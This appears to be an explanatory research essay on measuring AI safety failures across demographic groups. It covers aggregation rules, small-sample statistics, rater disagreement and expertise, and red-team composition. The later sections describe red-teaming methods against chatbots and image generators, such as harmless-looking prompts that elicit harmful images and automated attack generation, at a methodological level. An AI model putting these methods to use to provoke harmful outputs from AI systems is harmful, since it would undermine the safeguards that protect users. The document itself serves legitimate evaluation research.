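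The table gives four ways to combine group results into one number. Here *w* is a group's share of conversations, *r* is its failure rate, *s* is the average severity of its failures, *G* is the number of groups, and Σ is the sum over all groups.

| Rule | Formula | Result | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population-weighted average | Σ(*w* × *r*) | 1.42% | A |
| Equal group weights | Σ*r* ÷ *G* | 5% | C |
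| Worst-group rate | largest *r* | 10% | C |
| Severity-weighted harm | Σ(*w* × *r* × *s*) | equivalent to 222 ordinary failures per 10,000 conversations | C |

The case for the population-weighted average is that a failure should count the same whoever suffers it. If all failures are equally bad, fixing the chatbot for A prevents 90 of them, while fixing it for C prevents 20. It would be odd for an injury to someone in A to matter less because A is a large group. The drawback is that small groups may always have to wait for fixes, however badly the chatbot works for them.

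Equal group weights suit the view that every community has the same claim to a working product, however few people speak its language. But the result depends on the choice of groups. If the developer split C into two dialect groups that each had a 10% failure rate, the average would rise from 5% to 6.25%, although nobody's experience had changed.

The worst-group rule resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle that social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the least advantaged. Pfohl and colleagues note that some researchers define fairness this way and train models to do as well as possible for the worst-served group. Taken literally, though, the rule means that lowering C's failure rate from 10% to 9.9% is better than eliminating every failure in A and B. The group with the highest failure rate also may not be the most disadvantaged in other ways.

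Severity weighting counts a wrong drug dose as worse than a wrong film title. It is the most sensible of the four rules when some failures are much worse than others, but someone has to score the severity, and people often disagree about it. In this example, the order changes at a severity of 4.5, so a developer who scores C's failures at 4 would fix A's first, while one who scores them at 5 would start with C's.

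The shares also need to measure *exposure*, the number of people or interactions that could have suffered the harm. If C's members each used the chatbot five times as often as everyone else, C would have 100 failures for every 90 in A, even if the failures were equally severe.

Published guidance does not settle the choice. NAAIMES suggests average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk, but the worst case is not necessarily the worst-served group. When Kawano and colleagues measured the errors in their own estimates, they gave every task type in a benchmark equal weight but weighted chatbot conversations by traffic, because an error there matters in proportion to the traffic it affects. Weighting by traffic is reasonable for judging a statistical method, but a developer who used it to prioritize repairs would give C 2% of the weight. Publishing each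 group's failure rate and exposure at least lets other people apply a different rule.

### When groups overlap

A test that measures one trait at a time can miss harms to people with a particular combination of traits. Barocas and colleagues cite the *Gender Shades* study, in which commercial software that classified faces by gender made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women or darker-skinned people overall. They therefore recommend reporting results for single groups and for combinations of them.

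Combining traits quickly increases the number of groups to test. Ten languages, four age bands, three gender categories and a yes-or-no question about disability produce 240 groups. At 100 prompts per group, a test would need 24,000 prompts, or 240,000 to check ten kinds of harm separately.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) shows how small subgroups can become when real data are divided by several traits at once. Its test set had 5,000 patients with diabetes, of whom 2,689 were women. Of these women, 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of gender, age and race or ethnicity, eight had fewer than ten patients and nearly half had fewer than 25.

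Evaluators often leave out such small groups or merge them into an "other" category. If the developer of the hypothetical chatbot merged B and C, their combined failure rate would be 5.2%. This would still reveal a problem, but it would understate C's failure rate by almost half.

Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a model works equally well for all 32 groups, and the developer tests each group with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, there is an 81% chance that at least one group will appear to have a problem. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. But a stricter threshold makes real problems harder to detect. With 32 comparisons, the developer would need about 200 prompts per group, instead of 100, to tell a 10% rate from a 1% rate. A less strict method, false discovery rate control,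 limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups.

Ranking groups by their worst results has the same problem. If 32 groups all have a true failure rate of 4% and the developer gives each one 25 prompts, there is a 92% chance that at least one group will have a measured rate of 12% or more. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries of the gaps between groups exaggerate them, because they treat chance variation as real. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) warns that a developer may then make unnecessary changes that leave the model worse for everyone. It corrects one such summary, the variance between groups, by subtracting the average squared standard error of the group results and treating a negative answer as zero.

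Testing in two rounds is more efficient. Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for possible gaps, from confirmatory ones, which test a stated hypothesis. A developer can search many groups with small samples, then write new prompts only for the groups where the model seems to do badly. The second round removes most of the false alarms, but it can't catch a problem in a group like C if the first round happened to find no failures there.

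### Borrowing information from other groups

Another response to small samples is to use results from other groups to improve each group's estimate. Statisticians call this partial pooling and usually do it with a multilevel model, which estimates the individual groups and the variation between them at the same time. In a simple version, a group's estimate is a weighted average of its own measured rate and the average of the other groups. The weight on its own rate is *V* ÷ (*V* + *E*), where *V* is the variance of the true rates between groups and *E* is the variance of the group's measured rate due to chance. The fewer prompts a group has, the larger *E* is and the further its estimate moves from its own measured rate towards the average of the other groups.

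Herlihy and colleagues found that methods of this kind were much more accurate than estimating each group separately, particularly for groups of 25 patients or fewer. Their own method also narrowed the confidence intervals by up to 20%, and the intervals still contained the true value about as often as they should. But it could not make up for all the missing data. They detected no differences between groups in how often the system overlooked patients who later returned to hospital. Because the intervals were so wide, they concluded that the samples were too small to tell, not that the system worked equally well for everyone.

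Kawano and colleagues had similar success on a benchmark with 34 task types and about 27 graded answers for each. Their best method reduced the typical error from 8.2 to 5.9 percentage points. Moving each result towards a common average helped very little by itself. Most of the improvement came from additional information, such as how often earlier models had answered the same questions correctly, and from pooling mainly between similar tasks. For groups of people, this suggests that estimates for Hausa should draw on results from languages in which models behave similarly, though evaluators would first have to identify those languages.

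Companies could also pool their data. *SureMap* (2024) considers the common case where several clients buy the same model and each tests it on its own users. Each client may have only a few people from a small group, but together they may have enough to test how well the model works for that group.

Pooling has a serious drawback for a group like C because it assumes that unusual results are partly due to chance. Suppose C is one of many groups, the others have an average failure rate of 3%, and true rates typically differ from that average by 4 points. If C has two failures in 20 prompts and this measured rate of 10% is correct, the formula still gives it a weight of only about 26%. The pooled estimate is 4.8%, less than half the true rate. With ten failures in 100 prompts, the estimate rises to 7.5%.

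NIST recommends multilevel models for analysing benchmarks more precisely, but notes that they need more assumptions than simple averages. Kawano and colleagues add that these assumptions matter most for the smallest groups, whose estimates rely most on data from other groups. Pooled estimates are therefore useful for deciding where to test next, but a low estimated failure rate is weak evidence that a small group is safe. A developer who wants to rule out a 10% failure rate in C still has to collect more prompts from C.

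## Who judges whether an output is harmful

People often disagree about which outputs are failures, although the calculations above assume they agree. Developers therefore usually ask several raters about each output and merge their answers into one label. If the label is "safe", the output never counts towards a failure rate and no one tries to fix it.

### How several ratings become one label

In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), raters read a conversation with a chatbot and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether it could lead to serious harm or contained misinformation. A single "yes" from a rater counted as a vote that the conversation was unsafe, and the majority vote across raters determined its label. Other researchers average scores on a scale and treat anything above a cut-off as harmful.

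Both methods can hide a harm that only some people recognise. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 replies that each contain a coded insult. One rater in five knows the code and calls every reply unsafe, while the rest call them all safe. The table shows what happens to each reply if the developer picks raters at random.

| Raters per reply | Chance that a majority flags it | Chance that at least one rater flags it |
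|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 49% |
| 5 | 6% | 67% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 99.6% |

With five raters, the vote flags about 6 of the 100 replies, and the developer records the other 94 as safe. Adding raters makes this worse, because the vote of a larger sample is more likely to match the view of most people, who see nothing wrong. Averaging the ratings doesn't help either. If the raters who know the code give a 4 on a scale from 0 to 4 and the others give a 0, the average in a large pool is 0.8, well below the midpoint.

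The developer could instead flag every reply that anyone objects to, but raters make mistakes. If each rater wrongly objects to 5% of harmless replies, a group of five will flag 23% of them and a group of 25 will flag 72%. So the developer needs to know whether a lone objection is an error or reflects something the other raters missed.

### Group differences in two large rater pools

For the main part of DICES, Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. All of them rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Differences between groups' ratings therefore can't come from reading different conversations. After removing 19 people for poor work, the researchers had 104 ratings of every conversation, compared with three to five in most projects.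 Just over 60% of these ratings were "safe" and 33% were "unsafe".

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIVE, a similar dataset of 1,000 AI-generated images that participants in an earlier challenge had submitted as unsafe. The 637 raters came from 30 groups that combined gender, age and ethnicity, such as Black women of Generation Z, and each image received about 32 ratings. Raters scored from 0 to 4 how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought other people would find it. The table gives average scores from an earlier report on the same data, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024).

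| Raters | Harm to themselves | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Generation Z | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Millennial | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Generation X | 0.96 | 1.27 |

Black raters gave the highest scores for how harmful outputs were to them personally, and white raters gave the lowest. Age made almost no difference. But the groups' scores overlapped heavily. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a white rater was about 0.57, and the probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference.

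The gaps between women and men and between Black and white raters shrank by more than half when raters estimated harm to others rather than to themselves. White raters estimated harm to others at 1.15 on average, close to the 1.20 that Black raters gave for themselves. This suggests that people can partly anticipate harm they don't feel, although the averages don't show that both groups were worried about the same images. The question a developer asks raters may therefore matter as much as which raters it chooses.

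Some groups defined by a combination of traits were more cohesive than groups defined by a single trait. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a ratio of 1 means that members agree with one another no more than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters overall, 1.30 for Black millennials, and 1.39 for Black members of Generation Z. These were the only results for single traits or pairs of traits that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

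To estimate how the choice of raters would affect an ordinary safety test, Rastogi and colleagues simulated one with five raters per image, drawn either from one group or from everyone else. Of the dataset's 450 bias images, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other raters would probably have passed. However, each image had only about six ratings from each ethnic group, so the simulation kept drawing nearly the same people. Some of those flags may therefore reflect the opinions of a few individuals more than those of their group.

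### Disagreement or mistakes?

The DICES researchers removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. These checks catch careless work without penalising unusual opinions. Removing raters who often disagree with the majority would be much riskier, because in the example of the coded insult it would remove the people who understand the code. But careful raters can misread a question, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet fully separate sincere disagreement from errors and the effects of badly designed tasks.

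Written explanations help show whether a rater had a reason for a score. One white woman in DIVE objected to an image of a secretary because, she wrote, a secretary doesn't have to be a woman. But in the 2024 report by Rastogi and colleagues, only 8.4% of ratings came with a comment.

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether each group in DIVE gave higher scores to more severe images. It used two measures, both of which need a reference for which images are unsafe. The first checks whether the share of unsafe images rises with each step of a group's scale, from 0 to 4. The second is essentially the chance that a group scores a random unsafe image above a random safe one. A group that separates safe from unsafe images but uses 2 and 3 interchangeably would do well on the second measure and less well on the first.

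Which groups of raters did worst depended on whose judgments served as the reference. When Mishra and colleagues used the labels of trained raters who followed written guidelines, Latinx and East Asian groups did worst on the first measure. When they used the judgments of all the other crowd raters, Black groups did worst on both measures. They suggest that the guidelines may cover harms to historically marginalised groups that the rest of the crowd overlooks. A developer who used these measures to exclude "unreliable" raters would therefore exclude different people depending on the reference, though Mishra and colleagues explicitly say that the measures are not a means of excluding groups.

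### How little a group label says about a person

If demographics strongly shape people's judgments, knowing a rater's demographics should help a model predict that person's ratings. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested this with about 112,000 toxicity ratings by 5,002 Americans. The basic model learned each rater's habits from that person's other ratings. The researchers then added components for gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and compared them with components for randomly assigned groups. The models with real demographic groups did not predict ratings significantly better than the basic model or the models with random groups.

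The ecological fallacy in the title of Orlikowski and colleagues' paper is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. They tested whether demographics help predict a person's ratings. This was a demanding test, because the person's own ratings may already contain whatever their demographics could add. The ratings also concerned toxicity in general, whereas Orlikowski and colleagues cite other work that found group differences when people judged attacks on their own group, such as LGBTQ raters judging homophobic comments.

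A follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), also tested predictions for people whose ratings the model had never seen. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on five sets of ratings, including DICES. For new raters, adding age, gender, race and education to the text made almost no difference. For familiar raters, these traits helped, but an arbitrary ID number helped much more. The traits helped most for raters whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, so the model was probably using the combination to identify individual raters. A 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues had found demographics more useful than ID numbers, and the researchers couldn't fully explain the conflict.

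In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) measured the influence of personal traits more directly by asking 100 Americans to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Most of the requests were borderline. Features of the requests, such as a risk of harm to children, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. With only 100 raters, some of those combinations may again have identified individual raters.

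In PluriHarms, experience of online abuse was among the strongest predictors of higher harm ratings, while race or ethnicity was not a significant predictor on its own. People's own past ratings were more informative. When GPT-4.1 was given 100 of a person's ratings, it predicted their ratings of other requests with an average error of about 20 points, compared with about 25 when it was given the group's average ratings instead.

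Raters' demographics can improve a model's predictions under the right conditions. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, split a hate-speech dataset into training and test sets in 1,400 different ways, always testing on new raters. Demographics helped most when raters in the training set largely agreed and those in the test set did not. In one favourable case, they raised the model's chance of ranking a hateful example above a harmless one from 64.7% to 66.0%. Shuffling the demographics among raters removed this gain, so the signal was real but small. On a second dataset, the improvement reached 7.5 percentage points for one small model. Mentioning demographics in a prompt, without any training, usually made predictions worse.

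Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, offer an explanation for these mixed results. They describe a rating as

*y* = *c* + *d* + *e*

where *c* is the general view of the text, *d* is the typical deviation of people with the rater's background, and *e* is everything particular to the individual. If *e* has a variance of σ², its contribution to the average of *n* people has a variance of only σ²/*n*. A large enough group therefore reveals *d*, even when *d* is tiny compared with the differences between individuals.

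Differences between individuals were much larger than differences between groups. Across three datasets, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in ratings of the same text, and in DICES the maximum was 1.7%. Two people from the same group were at most 3.1 percentage points more or less likely to agree than two people from different groups. Demographics therefore barely improved predictions for individuals, but they did improve predictions of group and population averages. Part of that improvement had little to do with group differences, as Wang and colleagues found that mentioning a rater's background also made models less likely to predict that everyone would agree.

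Two groups can differ on average even when group membership barely helps predict one person's judgment. Suppose 45% of women and 35% of men consider a reply harmful. A survey of 500 women and 500 men would almost certainly show that women object more often. But the best guess for any one woman or man would still be that they don't object, and gender would explain only about 1% of the variation in judgments.

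### What quotas can achieve

A developer who wants a diverse rater pool may set quotas for each group. With the same figures, if the developer recruits five women and five men, more men than women will object to the reply in about a quarter of such panels. The developer would need about 370 raters of each gender to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference on this one reply. A single recruit can't represent a group, and treating one as its spokesperson would commit the ecological fallacy.

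Quotas still prevent a pool from leaving a group out entirely, and they let the developer examine that group's ratings separately. They don't protect a minority from a majority vote. If the people who know the coded insult make up a fifth of the population and get a fifth of the places, the other raters will still outvote them. The developer has to look at the group's ratings before merging them with the rest or training a model on them.

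The small effects in these studies are also averages over many texts or images. A trait that explains 1.7% of the variation overall could be decisive for a few outputs, such as a slur that only one community recognises. This is a reason to choose raters for their knowledge of the content instead of applying the same quotas to every test. To test for caste bias, a developer needs raters who know what a surname implies about caste, and a pool balanced by age and gender may contain none.

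So far, models have been poor replacements for missing human raters. When Rastogi and colleagues prompted a small Gemma model to rate images as a member of a demographic group, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.23 with that group's real ratings.

### When the raters are experts

Developers can also rely on specialists, who should recognise dangers that the public misses. In DICES, the company's own safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of conversations. The experts alone judged 30% of conversations unsafe, and the crowd's majority alone judged 4% unsafe. A developer who used this diverse crowd's majority vote instead of the experts' judgments would therefore have recorded far fewer failures.

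In contrast, Rastogi and colleagues report that 25% of images in the DIVE dataset were safe according to a majority of trained raters but unsafe according to the diverse raters. Bias images caused the most disagreement. The selection of images partly explains the 25% figure, because the researchers gave priority to images that only two of five trained raters had called unsafe, so the trained raters were bound to look lenient.

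Experts in the same field can disagree too. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists scored eight qualities from 1 to 5, after a 90-minute session practising with the scales and discussing their differences. Their reliability was still poor. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between answers, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually want at least 0.40.

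The psychiatrists disagreed most on some of the most dangerous subjects. Their scores deviated by an average of 0.60 points on answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, 0.57 on answers about self-harm, and 0.46 on answers about ADHD. These differences are modest on a five-point scale, and an intraclass correlation can be low because the answers are similar in quality as well as because raters disagree.

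The pattern of disagreement is stronger evidence that the psychiatrists applied different standards. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for making the limits of AI clear, and gave high marks only when the chatbot explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that the second gave a 4. Those two scores average 3, which matches neither standard.

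The study had only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it can't show how common each view is. Each psychiatrist rated every answer only once, so Jafari and colleagues couldn't check how consistent each one's ratings were. As one of the psychiatrists put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." A larger panel, such as the one OpenAI consulted, would give a more precise average but wouldn't settle which standard to apply.

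### What a rater pool can stand for

Whether expertise or representativeness matters more depends on the question. Whether a tuberculosis patient can stop treatment after two months has a correct answer, and polling the public would be a poor way to find it. Whether an image demeans Black women depends partly on how Black women see it, so medical or legal training can't replace asking them. Many mental-health answers raise both kinds of question. A developer could ask clinicians whether the advice is sound and patients whether it would make them seek help or close the chat.

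Ratings from even a well-chosen pool are evidence only about people like its members. The raters in PluriHarms and the main part of DICES all lived in the United States and judged English text, so their ratings can't show how people in Kano would judge a reply in Hausa. Raters also judge only what the developer shows them, so they will never see a harmful reply that no tester has provoked.

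## Who searches for failures: the make-up of red teams

Unlike raters, red team members choose where to look for failures, so their backgrounds can affect which failures anyone sees. In the earlier example of the coded insult, adding raters made a majority vote less likely to catch the harm. Adding people to a red team helps, because only one member needs to know the code and think of trying it. But if the developer recruits where nobody knows the code, even a very large team will find the insult only by accident.

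Even after a red-teamer finds a harm, the people who check it may not recognise it. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) was an online contest in which participants typed harmless-looking prompts into image generators and submitted any harmful pictures that resulted. In the first round, participants labelled 407 submissions as stereotypes or bias, but a majority of the five professional raters who checked each submission chose that label for only three. For sexually explicit images, the figures were 821 and 769. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's experiences strongly influence what they see as a stereotype, and say their 14 raters were probably much less diverse than the participants. Participants also earned points for each rater who called the image unsafe, so the contest rewarded them for finding harms that the raters would recognise.

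### What is known about red-teamers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a large early exercise in which Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to make chatbots misbehave. Roughly 50 of them produced about 80% of the 38,961 attacks. Of the 115 participants who completed a demographic survey, 94 were white, ten were Black, three were Asian and one was Hispanic. About two-thirds had a college degree, twice the national share.

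The researchers collected the attacks anonymously, so they couldn't test whether people of different backgrounds looked for different things. They did find gaps in what participants tried. The models were trained partly on computer code, but nobody tried to make them write harmful programs. The company's own staff found successful kinds of attack that the paid participants had missed. Reviewers who sorted a sample of the attacks by topic often chose "Other", which suggests that the list of topics was also incomplete.

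These gaps don't all come from demographics. Ganguli and colleagues kept their instructions open-ended to encourage creativity. They think that mentioning code or recruiting more specialists might have produced code-related attacks. They also paid a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some participants reused a template to save time.

Developers have published little about who does red teaming. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) noted in *STAR* that very few red-teaming reports documented participants' demographics. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. The interviewees worked in eight countries, but all had a computer science background and 15 were PhD students. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part. Companies often keep their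 red teaming confidential, so outsiders know least about the teams whose findings are most likely to reach a developer directly.

### Telling people where to look

Weidinger and her colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to control what red-teamers searched for, rather than leave it to each person's imagination. In their method, STAR, software generated separate instructions for each conversation. The instructions specified a rule to make the chatbot break and a situation to imitate, such as looking for information. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, they also specified a target group defined by race, gender or both. In January 2024, 225 red-teamers produced 8,360 conversations this way.

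The instructions had a large effect on what people tested. The researchers combined their conversations with samples from Anthropic's exercise and from a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON hacker convention, then grouped them all by meaning. Two of the resulting groups, mainly about gender bias and racism, contained 42% of the STAR conversations, 6% of Anthropic's and 3% of those from DEF CON. The earlier exercises had given people more freedom, but participants still clustered around certain subjects, such as crime in one and passwords in the other.

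The comparison also included about 3,200 conversations that real users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. About 30% of these were grouped under advice and recommendations, a group that made up no more than 1.3% of any red-teaming sample. The comparison is rough because the grouping may partly reflect writing style, and users may flag answers that are merely unhelpful. Still, all three red teams seem to have spent little time on what users complained about most.

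Weidinger and colleagues then tested whether people are better at finding failures that affect their own group. They assigned half of the attacks on each demographic group to its members and half to other people. Members made the chatbot break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and non-members in 29%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Group membership did affect how raters judged these conversations. Raters from the targeted group said the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for other raters. This gap in ratings was clear for hate speech but not for stereotypes.

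Gaikwad cites STAR as evidence that evaluators catch the failures their background prepares them to expect. The results support this for raters but not for red-teamers. They don't refute it for red-teamers either, because the instructions told them which group to target and which rule to break. If background mainly affects what people think to test, these instructions removed most of its influence. The experiment also measured how often red-teamers succeeded, and two groups with the same success rate could have found quite different failures.

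All the participants lived in the United States and worked in English. The researchers recruited for a range of races and genders, but only about 1% of participants were Muslim and 1% Hindu, or three or four people each. Few participants could have recognized from personal experience that an output violated a Muslim or Hindu norm.

### The same form in Ghana, Nigeria and India

For *Going PLACES* (2026), Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues took the format of the online contest Adversarial Nibbler to students at four universities, in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and Mangalore (Karnataka) and Phagwara (Punjab) in India. They chose these cities partly because people outside capitals and major urban centres are especially likely to be missing from safety data. Participants entered a prompt, looked at 12 images and submitted any that they considered harmful.

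| | Adversarial Nibbler | PLACES |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-image pairs | 3,025 | 26,139 |
| Different prompts | 2,396 | 20,553 |
| People who submitted them | 104 | At least 524 |
| Participants | Open to anyone online; an estimated 57% in North America | Students at four universities |
| Guidance | Written instructions and answers to common questions | The same form, plus workshops, daily supervision and regular feedback |
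| Main rewards | A leaderboard and a chance to publish | Payment or other benefits, depending on the university |
| Prompts with a culturally specific term | 74% | 58% |

Only 83 prompts appeared in both datasets. Participants in PLACES also reported a smaller share of sexual images and more stereotypes and bias.

The form listed four categories of harm: sexual content, violence, stereotypes and bias, and hate or harassment. Participants could also choose "Other" and explain what was wrong. Rastogi and colleagues found many objections in these explanations that were based on religious norms, local customs and omens. Students in India objected to images of a Hindu man eating beef in front of a god and of people wearing sandals in a temple. Students in Ghana objected to a picture of Ga fishermen fishing on a Tuesday, when custom forbids it. A student in Karnataka reported an image of a monitor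 lizard inside a house, which many people there consider a very bad omen.

In some of these cases the image generator drew exactly what the participant had asked for, while in others it introduced the problem itself. Asked for an African man waving, it drew a man waving with his left hand, which participants in Ghana considered rude. When someone asked for a surgeon from the Ewe, a Ghanaian ethnic group, the generator drew a white man operating on a sheep.

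Developers have a good reason to correct the surgeon, but what they should do about the fishermen is less obvious. Blocking every image that breaks a custom would stop people from illustrating a news story or a novel, and members of the same community may disagree about the custom. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how a model should respond in such cases.

The first round of Adversarial Nibbler had already produced images of a Jewish person eating a cheeseburger and a Muslim drinking alcohol, and its form gave a Quran covered in ham as an example of an unsafe image. A mostly North American and European group could therefore recognise that an image might violate a religious norm, but PLACES added many norms that this group had not reported, including some that few outsiders would know.

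### The effect of the people and the effect of the coaching

A simple comparison of the two projects can't show how much the participants' backgrounds mattered, because the projects differed in many other ways. They used the same form but only some of the same image generators, and a failure in one generator may not occur in another. PLACES was also more than eight times as large, so it would probably have contained more unusual subjects even with similar participants.

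The small overlap is weak evidence. People can word a prompt in countless ways, so two groups of North Americans might also share very few prompts, and the study didn't make that comparison. Much of the earlier data on subjects missing from PLACES came from one person, who supplied about 37% of all submissions in the contest's first round. The estimate that 57% of participants were North American comes from visits to the contest's website, so it doesn't show where most of the prompts came from.

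The PLACES participants also received a lot of coaching. In workshops, they practised writing prompts based on local metaphors and cultural symbols. During the project, the researchers encouraged them to draw on their own experiences and surroundings, and sent supervisors examples of prompts to imitate and prompts to avoid. The prompts to avoid included stock phrases that participants kept reusing and that resembled the workshop's own examples. The coaching clearly influenced what participants typed, and it probably explains part of the shift towards cultural harms and away from sexual ones.

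Culturally specific terms appeared in a larger share of the earlier prompts, which seems to contradict this. But the earlier participants referred mostly to art, and in the contest's first round many of the words most closely associated with sexual images were artists' names. The PLACES prompts referred more often to food, places, rituals and social life. A count that treats a famous illustrator and a Ghanaian fishing taboo as equally cultural is a poor measure of whose harms a dataset covers.

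Even the comparison of subjects is uncertain, because a language model sorted the references. In a test on 93 prompts, the model was almost always right about whether a prompt contained a cultural reference, but it correctly classified only a quarter of the references to food, compared with 92% of those to ritual.

Comparing the four universities gives better evidence about the participants, because they used the same image generators and had similar training. Students in India more often reported harms related to religion, while those in Ghana and Nigeria more often reported harms related to race or ethnicity. However, each university had its own supervisors and recruitment methods. Contributions were also uneven, with 81 people in Ghana supplying 6,565 pairs and 183 in Nigeria supplying 5,152.

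Such local differences can greatly affect whether a harm gets into the data, even when the red team includes people who know about it. In Kano, students gave a written explanation under "Other" for only 0.3% of their submissions, compared with 15% to 21% elsewhere, so the researchers had to leave Nigeria out of their analysis of new harms. The form's other options probably didn't cover every harm in Kano, since some Nigerian participants had objected during the workshops to an image of a cat's eye, which they associated with witchcraft. Participants in both Nigeria and Ghana were paid per prompt, so the payment method alone can't explain the difference.

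The content of particular reports is the strongest evidence that background matters. A coach can encourage a student to think about local taboos, but can't tell the student that Ga fishermen stay ashore on Tuesdays without already knowing it. So the participants probably determined which local harms could be reported, and the coaching affected how often they were. But the participants were university students working with English materials, so they were probably younger, better educated and more familiar with Western media than most people in their regions, and may have missed harms that a farmer or an elderly person would notice.

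An experiment could separate the effect of students' backgrounds from the effect of coaching. Researchers could recruit students in Cape Coast and Ohio. Half of each group would get the contest's open instructions, and the other half would get the PLACES coaching. Everyone would use the same image generators, receive the same pay and submit the same number of prompts. Ghanaians would recognise some of the reported harms. If coached students in Ohio reported nearly as many of these harms as coached students in Cape Coast, background would matter less than PLACES suggests. If uncoached students in Cape Coast reported hardly any of them, recruiting local people without preparing them would achieve little.

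### Can software find a missing category?

Of the 22 creators of red-teaming datasets whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 20 described their work as exploring a vast space of possible prompts, and they judged the results by measures such as the share of attacks that succeed. Software is good at this kind of search. Gaikwad cites several benchmarks on which automated attackers found more vulnerabilities than people did.

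Automation also spares people an unpleasant job. The PLACES project provided a mental health counsellor for the students in Punjab, and roughly 39% of them used the service.

Those benchmarks count only failures on a given list, and Gaikwad uses an example from cryptography to show why software may not detect failures missing from that list. Researchers spent years testing the mathematics of security systems, but in 1993 Ross Anderson found that almost all fraud at cash machines came from faulty equipment, poor installation and human procedures. Better automatic attacks on the mathematics would not have revealed this. A whole field can therefore search in the wrong place, but 1990s code-breaking software is a poor guide to what a language model can suggest.

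Language models have helped people extend the search for failures to more places. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) had four language models write variations on 1,000 prompts from Adversarial Nibbler. The 27,650 new prompts caused failures about as often as the originals, and the number of places mentioned rose from 58 to 535. This could reveal stereotypes about places that no participant had thought to mention, without the cost of recruiting someone from each one.

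But every new prompt started from a human one in the contest's four categories, so the method wasn't built to find failures outside them. The researchers also relied on automatic classifiers to count the failures. These can detect nudity, but they aren't designed to flag a fisherman working on a Tuesday. When Rastogi and colleagues ran a classifier for violent, sexual and dangerous images on the PLACES submissions, it rated 55.5% of them safe. Participants may have been too quick to call some of these images harmful. Even so, an automated red team that relied on this classifier would have counted more than half of the submissions as failed attacks.

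The case for automation is stronger if software does more than vary existing prompts. Language models are trained on text about customs all over the world, so a developer could ask one which images might offend people in coastal Ghana. Azime and colleagues had already used a model to write country-specific scenarios for *AfriGuard*. Ganguli and colleagues describe earlier work in which an automated red team identified groups of people whom a chatbot discussed offensively. In PLACES, a language model helped find the new categories by sorting the students' explanations into themes, and two researchers then checked the themes. But the model was working from harms that people had already noticed, and the researchers warn that it may have missed themes unfamiliar to it.

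Human red teams, like automated ones, don't reliably notice missing categories of harm. None of Anthropic's 324 participants tested harmful code. It is therefore more useful to compare software with people who have relevant local knowledge than with human testers in general. Gaikwad proposes separate scores for how efficiently a red team searches a given list of harms and how quickly it adds harms that nobody had listed.

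He also says he would be proved wrong if an automated attacker confined to an English-centred list found harms specific to other places as often as evaluators from those places do. This test is demanding because the software would have to find what the list omits without leaving the list. A fairer test would give software and local people the same four categories, budget and image generator, and let both propose new categories. It would need to use a region that PLACES did not cover, since a model may have learned the published answers.

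Other people from the region would then judge all the proposals without knowing where they came from, because a language model can invent a convincing taboo as easily as it can recall a real one. The result would be the number of confirmed new harms for a given cost, which none of these studies has measured. If software did as well as the local red team, developers could use it to search many more regions, but they would still need people in each one to check its findings.

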